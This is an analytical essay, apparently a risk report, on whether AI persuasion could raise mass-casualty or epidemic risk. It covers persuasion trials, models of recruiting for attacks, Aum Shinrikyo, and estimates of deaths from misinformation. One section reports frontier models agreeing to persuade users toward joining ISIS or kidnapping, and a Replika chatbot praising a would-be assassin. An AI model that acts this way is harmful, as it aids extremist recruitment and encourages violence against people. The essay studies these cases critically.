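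The experiments studied beliefs and behaviour far removed from treason or killing. Participants risked a few pounds at most, and nobody asked them to break a law or betray a friend. Researchers can't ethically test whether AI could persuade people to commit such serious acts, although companies do test separately whether their models will produce material that promotes terrorism. King's colleagues are exploring how to study deeply held personal beliefs. That would bring the evidence closer, but changing such a belief is still different from persuading someone to commit a crime.

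The petition experiments give some idea of how people might respond to more serious requests. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it prompted action mainly among people who did. Millions of people sympathise with animal welfare but have never signed a petition, whereas very few sympathise with poisoning a city. If the pattern holds, AI could be better at turning sympathisers into accomplices than at persuading a chemist with no such sympathies to help.

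The experiments might also understate the danger because the persuaders and their targets were strangers, and messages from people we know can be unusually effective. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would have an advantage that a 14-minute conversation doesn't provide, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 the debating contest's researchers contacted their participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new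 decision to donate. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up. Even so, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as volunteers telling researchers what they want to hear.

How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on how long its effects have to last for the plot to work. A technician has to believe a fake inspector only until the alarm is off. False beliefs about a vaccine have to last until the appointment, and a recruit has to stay committed while the weapon is built, though a recruit who has already broken the law may find it hard to leave after the persuasion wears off. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would prevent the fading, or whether their effects would add up.

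### What the numbers can supply to the product model

For harms that work through a large public, the experiments provide one of the numbers that must be multiplied to estimate the overall effect, the average effect on people who have the conversation. The number of people who have it must come from another source. Suppose that 2% of a country talks to a persuasive AI about some policy, and that the average effect is 13 points at first and 2 points ten months later. Opinion across the whole country would move by 0.26 points at first, and 0.04 points of that shift would remain after ten months. If half the country heard the same arguments from an assistant it already used, the figures would be 6.5 points and 1 point. A shift of a few points can decide a close vote or change the course of an epidemic, provided that it carries over into what people do.

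The contests with humans do not give a single multiplier for AI uplift. The AI was about 1.6 times as effective as the elite debaters at changing opinions and about 3.2 times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. At human typing speed, it had no advantage over the coached debaters. A modeller could defend any of these figures, and the choice could change the estimated risk by a factor of three.

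Recruitment is harder still, because it depends on rare, extreme responses. Suppose that people's willingness to join a plot follows a bell curve, and that only those at least four standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average would join, or about 32 people in a million. An AI that made everyone more willing by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise the number to about 48. A second AI that made some people more willing and others less, increasing the spread by 5% without changing the average, would raise it to about 70. A third AI that moved the moderate majority a long way but did not affect the extremes would leave it at 32. The second AI would be the most dangerous of the three, but it would rank last in a standard persuasion experiment, which measures average effects.

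Larger experiments of the same kind would not easily solve this. If 32 people in a million are potential recruits, a sample of 76,977 would contain two or three, too few to show whether a conversation had doubled their number. The experiments also measure agreement with a policy, not willingness to help. A modeller of the recruitment step has to look instead at the records of people who joined such plots and at what persuaded them.

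## Recruiting skilled people for mass-casualty attacks

The fullest record of skilled people joining a mass-casualty plot comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the sect's weapons programmes largely from interviews with its members, some of them awaiting execution.

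### How a yoga school acquired scientists

Aum began in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its founder, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, offered his students enlightenment and supernatural powers, and in time he told them that only his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. Danzig and colleagues profile the six men who led the sect's scientific work, and none seems to have joined to make weapons. Hideo Murai, a physics graduate, had lost interest in his job at a steel company when he came across Aum's writings on yoga and psychic powers. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a medical student, hoped the sect could explain the confusing altered states of consciousness he had experienced. Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry student, went to a session with a friend in 1989 and felt himself leave his body. His parents later shut him in at home to keep him away, but he escaped to the sect.

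Five of the six had joined by early 1988, about a year before Asahara ordered his first murder, which the sect kept secret. Recruiters only had to ask unhappy young graduates to try yoga, which was much easier than asking a chemist to help kill commuters. Asahara asked for more once the recruits had given up their jobs, savings and families.

The crimes also escalated gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during training, and the inner circle burned the body to avoid bad publicity. The next year, they strangled the dead man's friend when he wanted to leave. That November they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Nakagawa, by then a junior doctor, took part and became depressed afterwards. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with videos of sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa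 told his interviewers that this had strengthened his trust in Asahara and that none of the later violence had troubled him.

Persuasion explains only part of how Aum Shinrikyo recruited skilled people for its attacks. The group drew people in with yoga classes, but it also killed a man who tried to leave, which was a threat to anyone else who might want to. As in the petition experiments, small requests led to larger ones, but the stakes were far higher, and the process required years and physical control over members.

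Aum also sought recruits with particular skills. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) describes a recruitment division that found followers through campus yoga classes, computer shops and noodle restaurants. Aum obtained lists of hundreds of Japanese soldiers to approach. Former members said that about 100 serving or former soldiers had joined, while the Japanese forces admitted to 20. Police found the names of dozens of members who worked for large electronics and chemical companies. Most officials and experts whom the Senate staff interviewed put total membership at 40,000 to 60,000, the majority in Russia. A movement that large probably contains some people with useful degrees, so it has less need to find a chemist who already wants to kill.

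### What the willing specialists achieved

Tsuchiya was probably the most important recruit. He reportedly confessed to leading the team that made the sarin the sect used in Matsumoto in 1994 and in Tokyo in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

The biological programme also had a willing specialist, Seiichi Endo, who had done research on viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University. Between 1990 and 1993 his group tried several times to attack people in and around Tokyo with biological agents, but nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of what the group believed was a deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

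The sect did not fail for lack of money, since Japanese officials put its assets at about $1 billion. Danzig told reporters in 2011 that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biological work of this kind takes "a hands-on feel". Endo lacked that feel because his training was in viruses and his project used bacteria.

The way Aum organised the work made things worse. According to Danzig and colleagues, a small group of leaders did most of it themselves, which protected the secret but cut them off from the skills of other members, some of whom may well have been better qualified. Devotion made Aum's scientists willing to kill, but it also led them to exaggerate their progress to please Asahara, who gave rank and resources to people who impressed him with their spiritual discipline. Although police pursued the sect half-heartedly, fear of a raid stopped the weapons work several times.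 *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to such projects, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement.

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, blames the sect's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. He thinks that if the group had cleared one hurdle, others would still have stopped it. In the product model, this means that several steps had almost no chance of success, so a more persuasive recruiter would barely have helped Aum's biological programme.

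### Skill that nobody can write down

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, draws on cases like this one, including the American and Soviet programmes, to argue that having the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. A programme also depends on intangible factors, such as how its managers organise the work and whether the people doing it share what they know.

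Her more recent essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives a Soviet example. A factory in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The factory's staff had detailed instructions and samples, and nobody had to persuade them to take part, but they still needed five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to their site.

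The missing ingredient was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot put fully into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that some of it belongs to one person, who may not know that he is doing anything special, and some lies in an organisation's habits. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, because no member holds all of it. A recruiter who wins over a single scientist therefore gets only that scientist's own knowledge and skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in 2012 that secret programmes have a further handicap, because hiding from the authorities restricts the sharing of knowledge that would let the group learn.

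If she is right, persuasion is rarely the limiting step in a biological plot, because most of the difficulty comes after the specialist agrees to help. Her argument may not apply to chemical weapons, though. If Danzig is right that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, recruiting one overcomes much more of the difficulty.

### Whether groups simply never find the right person

The same history can also be read as showing that people who are both skilled and willing are so rare that hardly any group ever gets one. On this view, Aum's biological programme did fail at recruitment, because the sect found the wrong kind of scientist.

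In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in an Oregon town, hoping to keep local people from voting in a county election. Hundreds fell ill, but nobody died. The attack was crude, and the nurse who already ran the commune's medical services had all the skill it required.

Al-Qaeda had a much larger ambition before 2001 but nobody to carry it out. Its leaders dealt with a Pakistani microbiologist and later took on Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology in the United States and was introduced by an allied militant group, Jemaah Islamiah. He worked in Afghanistan for some months, but the American invasion ended the project and no attack came of it. Although Al-Qaeda was then among the best-known militant organisations in the world, with thousands of sympathisers, it had to rely on a personal introduction to fill one post.

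The third case is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt that the evidence proves his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker had spent much of his career working with anthrax, and no recruiter was involved.

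Bleek counts the 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo's programme as the only two known non-state attempts to make and spread airborne biological weapons. Aum had money, staff and a specialist whose expertise did not fit the work, and its biological attacks harmed nobody. The letter writer, apparently an army scientist with the right skills and no staff, killed people. This favours the view that success depends on having the right person. But an army scientist also has a working laboratory and years of practice alongside colleagues, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a secret group can seldom build that kind of support. Two cases are too few to show whether the person's skills or the institution's support made the difference.

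The rarity of attacks also does not show whether groups struggle to recruit skilled people. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum that a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction would occur within five or ten years. No attack on that scale followed. Groups may have been unable to find the right person, but they may also have found him and failed for other reasons, or very few may have tried.

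### The recruiter's dilemma

A group may fail to find the right person partly because recruiting is dangerous. A stranger may report the recruiter, and an eager volunteer may be a spy. Hegghammer (2012), in *The recruiter's dilemma*, studied al-Qaeda's recruitment in Saudi Arabia in the early 2000s, using mainly the group's own magazines, films and biographies of dead members. He had no first-hand accounts by recruiters. He argues that recruiters respond to these risks by looking for signs of sincerity that are too hard for an impostor to fake. The Saudi recruiters preferred veterans of foreign wars to radicals from other networks, and liked men who knew poetry or wept during prayer. They were reluctant to recruit on the internet.

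A little algebra shows how the danger limits what persuasion can do. As in the earlier example of plotters who approach one person after another, each person may join (with probability s), report the recruiter (with probability r) or do nothing. This time the recruiter keeps asking until someone joins or reports him. Let P be the chance that he gets a recruit before a report. Either the first person joins, or that person does nothing and the recruiter is back where he started:

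P = s + (1 − s − r)P, which gives P = s/(s + r).

With invented values of 0.10 for s and 0.05 for r, he would succeed 67% of the time. If AI doubled his persuasive power, raising s to 0.20, he would succeed 80% of the time, only a fifth more often.

| Invented situation | s | r | Recruit before report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Twice as persuasive | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
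| Half as likely to provoke a report | 0.10 | 0.025 | 80% |
| Only one report in five leads police to him | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Hostile audience | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Hostile audience, twice as persuasive | 0.002 | 0.05 | 4% |

The result depends only on the ratio of s to r, so halving the number of reports helps the recruiter exactly as much as doubling the number of recruits. If he can use a false identity, most reports will not lead to him, and in this example that helps him more than persuasiveness. Doubling s nearly doubles his chances only when almost everyone refuses, which is likely with chemists, but even then he fails 96% of the time.

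A programme that must recruit three specialists in turn without being reported succeeds with probability 0.67³, or about 30%, at the starting values. If s doubles, the probability rises to 0.8³, or 51%. Better persuasion therefore gives a relative increase of about 70%, compared with 20% when only one recruit is needed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that one specialist is not enough supports two conclusions. A persuasive recruiter matters less because the technical steps will probably fail anyway, but matters more if those steps can succeed, because he must persuade several people.

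People who join may also betray the group later. Hegghammer thinks persuasion matters little to terrorist recruiters, since a recruit who needs a lot of it is by definition untrustworthy. Suppose one in ten ordinary recruits later goes to the police, but half of the extra people whom AI talks into joining do so. The chance of getting a loyal recruit is then 0.09/0.15, or 60%, without AI and 0.14/0.25, or 56%, with it. The half is a guess, and AI would improve the recruiter's chances if the rate were low enough, but experiments that record only whether people agree would not measure these betrayals.

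AI may also make trust harder to establish. An undercover officer can use a chatbot to write as fervently as a true believer, so such messages become weaker evidence of sincerity. Careful recruiters would then have more reason to rely on old friends and wartime comrades, whom a chatbot cannot imitate.

### What AI has done so far

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tested whether AI models would try to talk people into extremism or serious crime. The researchers told each model to persuade a user on one of 600 topics, ranging from the merits of cake over pie to kidnapping people for ransom. A second model played the user, and a third judged whether the first model's messages were attempts to persuade.

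Many leading models complied when asked to persuade users on harmful topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to persuade a user to join the Islamic State group, wrote arguments that the researchers describe as empathic and coercive. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time on clearly harmful topics, but almost never after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples. The researchers reported the Gemini results to Google, and a later version was more than 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics.

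These results show how easily a would-be recruiter could get help from the models of mid-2025. They do not show that the help would work, because no one tested the persuasion on people. Kowal and colleagues measured attempts at persuasion partly to avoid the ethical limits on human experiments, and they argue that for the gravest crimes even a low rate of success would do serious harm. That is true of attacks anyone can carry out, but a low rate of success across the whole public would yield very few chemists for a plot that needs one.

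A chatbot has also encouraged an attacker without a recruiter directing it. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Chail was seriously mentally ill, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot had no aim and simply agreed with him.

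Encouragement of this kind avoids the recruiter's dilemma, because there is no organisation for the attacker to betray. It would be most dangerous if the person already had the skills and a laboratory, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters apparently did. Very few people are in that position, and fewer still are close to violence, but the chatbot would not have to find them, because they might already be confiding in it. It is not known how often such conversations occur or whether they ever change what someone does.

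### Whether AI can replace the specialist

Plotters would have less reason to recruit a specialist if AI could teach an amateur to do the work. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that AI changes a great deal if information is the hard part of making a weapon, and less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with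 the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on one task, growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this could also be chance. For 21 of the 22 detailed steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

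The participants' experience fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise as wrong.

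The trial was too small to rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and later participants might use them better. Other features of the trial make the danger look larger than it was. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one working process. Even those who finished had done much less than a weapons programme requires.

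Even if an amateur with AI could do the specialist's job 5% of the time, the plotters in the earlier example, who have a 0.2 probability of finding a skilled recruit, would have only a 0.24 probability of completing the expertise step. Doubling their chance of finding a recruit would then raise that probability to 0.43, a gain of 79%, compared with 100% if AI offered no alternative. The evidence from mid-2025 therefore suggests that AI had done little to make recruitment unnecessary.

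AI might instead make less qualified recruits more useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts are better placed to use it, but adds that they would still have to test its advice in the laboratory. Endo, a trained scientist in a neighbouring field, had a much smaller gap in expertise than the trial's undergraduates. If AI could close gaps like his, many more people would be suitable recruits. A recruiter could then approach the most sympathetic of them rather than the best qualified, which would raise s and lower r without making him any more persuasive.

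## Health misinformation and deaths in epidemics

An epidemic gets worse when a very large number of people each take slightly less care than they otherwise would, for instance by putting off a vaccination or going to crowded bars for another week. Unlike a chemist recruited for a plot, these people don't need special skills or any wish to do harm. The recruiter's dilemma doesn't arise, because someone who reads a false post about a vaccine is no threat to the person who wrote it.

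A message has to pass through several links before it kills anyone. People see it, some believe it, some of those change their plans, and some of those change what they do. A few then catch the disease or pass it on, and a few of the infected die. Researchers rarely measure all of these links separately, so a shorter formula is more useful:

deaths = N × e × Δ × c × d

N is the population size, and e is the share of people who see the message. Δ is the average fall in intention to get vaccinated among those who see it, c is the share of that fall that turns into missed vaccinations, and d is the number of extra deaths per missed vaccination. Δ includes the message's effect on belief, and d includes the risk of infection. Most studies measure one or two of these quantities, and most disputes about death tolls come from guesses about the others.

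### From a false post to a change of plan

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial of 8,001 people in the UK and the US. In September 2020, participants saw either factual information or five widely shared pieces of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who saw the misinformation, the share who said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by about 6 percentage points.

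That is a large effect for five posts, but no COVID-19 vaccine had been approved at the time, so participants were predicting their response to a product whose safety results they hadn't seen. They also answered immediately after reading posts that they might have scrolled past at home. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the trial could not reproduce a real social media platform.

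Other experiments found similar but weaker or less consistent effects. In one, reading a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 made people less willing to keep their distance from others but had much less effect on their willingness to socialise safely. In another, false information slightly reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated but did not change the other intentions measured. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect on intentions is small.

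Vaccine experiments usually leave out the next link, c. According to *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, stated intentions are strong but imperfect predictors of behaviour in areas such as drinking and attendance at health screening. It is reasonable to expect that some of the 6-point fall in intentions in Loomba's trial would lead to fewer vaccinations, but the trial did not measure how much.

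### What people actually saw on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated exposure and effect together in a 2024 paper in *Science*. They ran experiments to measure how much particular vaccine headlines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effects of thousands of other links that Americans had shared on Facebook. They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times people had seen it, which gives e × Δ in the formula.

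MIT Sloan (2024) reported that posts fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view than misleading stories that had not been flagged. But far more people saw the unflagged stories, many of them from mainstream news outlets. The typical example was an accurate report of a healthy young person who died after a vaccination, under a headline that suggested the vaccine was to blame. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged vaccine-sceptical content had 46 times the impact of the flagged falsehoods.

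The researchers also made an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the unflagged content. If the ratio of 46 to 1 also applies here, the flagged falsehoods prevented about 65,000 vaccinations.

The main weakness is that the study extrapolates from experiments to the platform. Participants who have to read a headline give it more attention than people scrolling past, so the estimated total could be too high. The study also covered only links, not memes or videos, and only one platform. These problems affect the total more than the ratio, because they would have to distort the estimates for the two kinds of content very differently to reverse a 46-fold gap.

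The result supports one of the claims made by Simon, Altay and Mercier, that reach matters more than the supply of falsehoods. It also undermines any defence that consists only of detecting false statements. A propagandist who spread only true stories about people who died after vaccination would pass a fact-check, and the AI models in the political experiments were most persuasive when they presented many facts.

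### Two television hosts and the first wave

The vaccine studies do not measure illness. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) came closer to tracing the whole chain from misinformation to death. It studied the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States, when the behaviours that mattered were washing hands and avoiding crowds.

The study compared *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, which Fox News broadcast one after the other. They had covered similar subjects in similar ways during 2019. Carlson began warning about the virus in late January 2020, while Hannity largely ignored or played down the threat until early March. By mid-March their coverage was much the same. For about six weeks, similar audiences had heard very different accounts of the danger.

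In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour in response to COVID-19 four or five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's viewers three or four days earlier. A few days can matter a lot when infections are doubling. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that the US could have avoided about half of its early COVID-19 deaths by imposing restrictions one week sooner.

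They then used an ordinary regression to compare deaths across counties in the same state, adjusting for factors such as age, income, health and how people voted. Deaths up to 28 March were 4% higher where *Hannity*'s audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's (a typical difference between areas).

This comparison could mislead if people who preferred Hannity also differed in some unmeasured way that made them more vulnerable. The researchers therefore looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with opinions about the virus. They multiplied two quantities:

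predicted extra *Hannity* viewing = (share of households with a television on at *Hannity*'s hour, leaving out Fox viewers) × (Fox's local popularity outside the two shows' hours)

In an area where people like Fox and tend to have the television on at that hour, more of them should watch Hannity simply because of the schedule. Using only this variation, the researchers estimated that deaths were 26% higher on 28 March and 38% higher a week later.

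| Cumulative deaths by | Ordinary comparison | Using the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | 4% higher | 26% higher |
| 11 April 2020 | 9% higher | 33% higher (weak evidence) |

The timing supports a causal explanation. The gap between the two hosts' coverage was widest in mid-February, and the gap in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later. The effect on cases followed about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths came last. A long-standing difference between the audiences would not obviously produce this pattern.

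The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because one method gives an estimate more than six times the other. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the smaller estimate as a plausible lower bound. The larger one assumes that evening television habits, combined with a liking for Fox, affected deaths only through these shows, which nobody can fully test. When the researchers left out five states with large early outbreaks, the estimated effect shrank and the statistical evidence for it weakened.

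The study also compares Hannity with Carlson, who was an outlier in the opposite direction. Carlson later interviewed a virologist who alleged that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon, so a programme that carried a conspiracy theory may have saved lives by making the virus sound frightening. Hannity contributed partly by not discussing the virus, at a time when some leading experts also expected the country to contain it. An earlier draft was titled "Misinformation During a Pandemic", but the published title, which refers to opinions, fits the evidence better.

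### What a death toll assumes

Studies that estimate deaths from misinformation usually start with deaths among unvaccinated people and work backwards to the cause. They have to exclude people who would have died even with the vaccine, and people who would have gone without it even if there had been no misinformation. Suppose that 10,000 unvaccinated people die, that the vaccine would have saved 90% of them, and that 30% of those it would have saved would have accepted it without misinformation. Misinformation then caused 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 2,700 deaths. Medical trials provide a decent estimate of the 90%. The 30% is very hard to observe, and published tolls differ mostly in what they use in its place.

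The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) gives an often-quoted estimate of deaths from COVID-19 misinformation. Its expert panel commissioned a simulation of Canada's population aged 12 and over from March to November 2021. Each simulated person had an age, a province, an attitude to vaccination and a weekly risk of infection. The panel adjusted the simulation until it matched the real epidemic, then ran it again assuming that nobody believed COVID-19 was a hoax or an exaggeration. In the second run, about 2.3 million more people accepted vaccination, and there were about 13,000 fewer hospital admissions and 2,800 fewer deaths, a reduction of 35%.

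The second run assumed that everyone who had called COVID-19 a hoax or exaggerated got vaccinated as soon as they could, so the panel replaced the 30% in the example above with 100%. The survey behind the model gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Among people who refused vaccination, 73% thought the disease was a hoax or exaggerated, and 85% thought that vaccines cause many problems that somebody covers up. Those shares add up to 158%, so at least 58% of refusers believed both. These roughly 1.2 million people would still have had a reason to refuse if they had stopped believing the disease was a hoax or exaggerated. If all of them had still refused, and their risks were typical, the toll would fall from 2,800 to about 1,300.

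The true figure might also be higher. The cover-up belief, which the panel modeled in a separate scenario, may come from misinformation too, and the simulation ended before the Omicron variant spread. The panel acknowledged that research directly attributing a specific harm to misinformation is scarce.

Estimates of American deaths that vaccination could have prevented are in the hundreds of thousands. Researchers generally compare death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated adults to calculate how many of the unvaccinated would have lived if they had taken the vaccine. This is a sound way to measure deaths from low vaccination, but it would greatly overstate deaths from misinformation because it includes people who couldn't get time off work, had a bad experience with a doctor, or understood the risk and accepted it.

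Comparisons by political party have a similar problem, because party registration is a poor measure of what someone has read or believed. In 2023 Wallace and colleagues matched death records to voter registrations in Florida and Ohio and compared deaths among Republicans and Democrats with the numbers expected from earlier years. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that previous studies found Republicans died of COVID-19 at higher rates than Democrats, especially after the vaccine roll-out. The timing suggests that differences in vaccination contributed.

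Some of the gap predates the vaccines. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compared counties over three periods. Early in the pandemic, the virus mainly hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, when few Americans could get a vaccine, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for poverty and other vulnerabilities. Governors' decisions about masks probably explain part of that difference, and a study of voters and vaccines would not account for them.

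### Whether misinformation causes distrust or expresses it

The share of refusers who would have accepted a vaccine if nobody had misled them is unknown, and it is also central to a wider dispute about whether misinformation causes refusal. Altay and colleagues found evidence that a small, distrustful group consumes most misinformation, which suggests that the distrust comes first. Budak and colleagues made a similar case in *Nature* in 2024. On this view, someone who says that COVID-19 is a hoax may be explaining a refusal he had already decided on, and without that claim he would look for another.

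Canadian history offers some support for this view. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, some Métis people, whom officials had given priority for vaccination, asked whether the government was using Indigenous communities to test the vaccine. Canadian researchers had carried out medical and nutritional experiments on Indigenous people without their consent, and a fact-check of the H1N1 vaccine would not have addressed that history. In Manitoba, health officials worked with Indigenous organisations, and about 60% of First Nations people got the vaccine, compared with 37% of the whole population.

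Even so, prior distrust cannot be the full explanation. Loomba and colleagues chose at random who saw the false posts, so distrust cannot explain the difference between their groups. The schedule-based estimate of Fox News's effect was an attempt to address the same problem outside an experiment. The Facebook study found that most of the damage came from mainstream stories that reached people well beyond the small group of committed sceptics.

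Distrust and misinformation also combine to cause vaccine refusal. A false story about a vaccine may have no effect on someone who trusts her doctor or someone who would never be vaccinated anyway, but may lead someone in between to refuse. Both distrust and misinformation then caused the refusal. To estimate the risk, we need to know how many people are in between. I would guess far fewer than the 2.3 million in the Canadian scenario, but nobody has measured the number well.

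### Two percentage points among 200 million adults

Suppose a campaign lowers vaccination by 2 percentage points in a country with 200 million adults, so that 4 million fewer people are vaccinated. If every 1,000 vaccinations prevent one death, the campaign causes 4,000 deaths. The number of deaths prevented per 1,000 vaccinations varies a great deal. For comparison, the Canadian model's published estimate is 2,800 deaths among 2.3 million people over nine months, or about 1.2 per 1,000.

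| Deaths prevented per 1,000 vaccinations | Where the value comes from | Deaths from 4 million missed vaccinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | invented, for young adults and a mild strain | 400 |
| 1 | the round figure above | 4,000 |
| 1.2 | Canadian model, March to November 2021 | 4,900 |
| 10 | invented, for frail old people in a severe wave | 40,000 |

Who refuses therefore matters as much as how many refuse. A campaign that reached a few hundred thousand people in their eighties could do more harm than one that reached millions of students.

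A fall of 2 points would also take a lot of persuasion. If half of all adults saw something as effective as Loomba's five posts, and two-thirds of the change in intention carried over into behaviour, the fall would be 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.67, or 2 points. The resulting 4 million missed vaccinations would exceed the upper estimate of those caused by all the unflagged sceptical content on Facebook.

At the Canadian rate, the 3 million vaccinations lost to unflagged content on Facebook would correspond to about 3,700 deaths, and the 65,000 lost to flagged falsehoods to about 80. These figures are rough because they combine an exploratory estimate for one country with a simulation of another, but they suggest where AI could make a difference. Doubling the impact of flagged falsehoods would add about 80 deaths, while increasing the impact of the accurate but misleading stories by a tenth would add about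 370. Either increase would be a serious harm, but far smaller than the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's 2025 framework counts as severe.

This arithmetic treats each missed vaccination as a separate loss, which works badly for diseases that vaccination can stop from spreading. Suppose each infected person would infect 15 others if nobody were immune, a common estimate for measles. With 94% of people immune, each case infects 15 × 0.06 = 0.9 others, and an outbreak dies out. With 92% immune, each case infects 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 others, and the outbreak grows. The same 2-point drop can therefore do almost nothing in one place and start an epidemic in another. Sceptics' finding that misinformation reaches a small, concentrated group is less reassuring for these diseases, because they can spread through a cluster of unvaccinated neighbours.

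### Chatbots that talk about vaccines

Most trials of chatbots on vaccination have tested whether they can persuade people to accept vaccines. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) reports a trial of 1,297 parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. Some parents talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, some read government health materials, and some did neither. The table gives the gain in intention over parents who did neither, in standard deviations.

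| What parents received | Gain in intention | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Government health materials | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot with a more conversational style | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The chatbots worked, but no better than a leaflet, and none of the three raised the number of parents who later reported that their child had been vaccinated. In the political experiments, conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message. Three minutes may be too short for a chatbot to show its advantage. The health materials may also have been unusually good, which would fit Google DeepMind's finding that its model had the least advantage over written cards on health.

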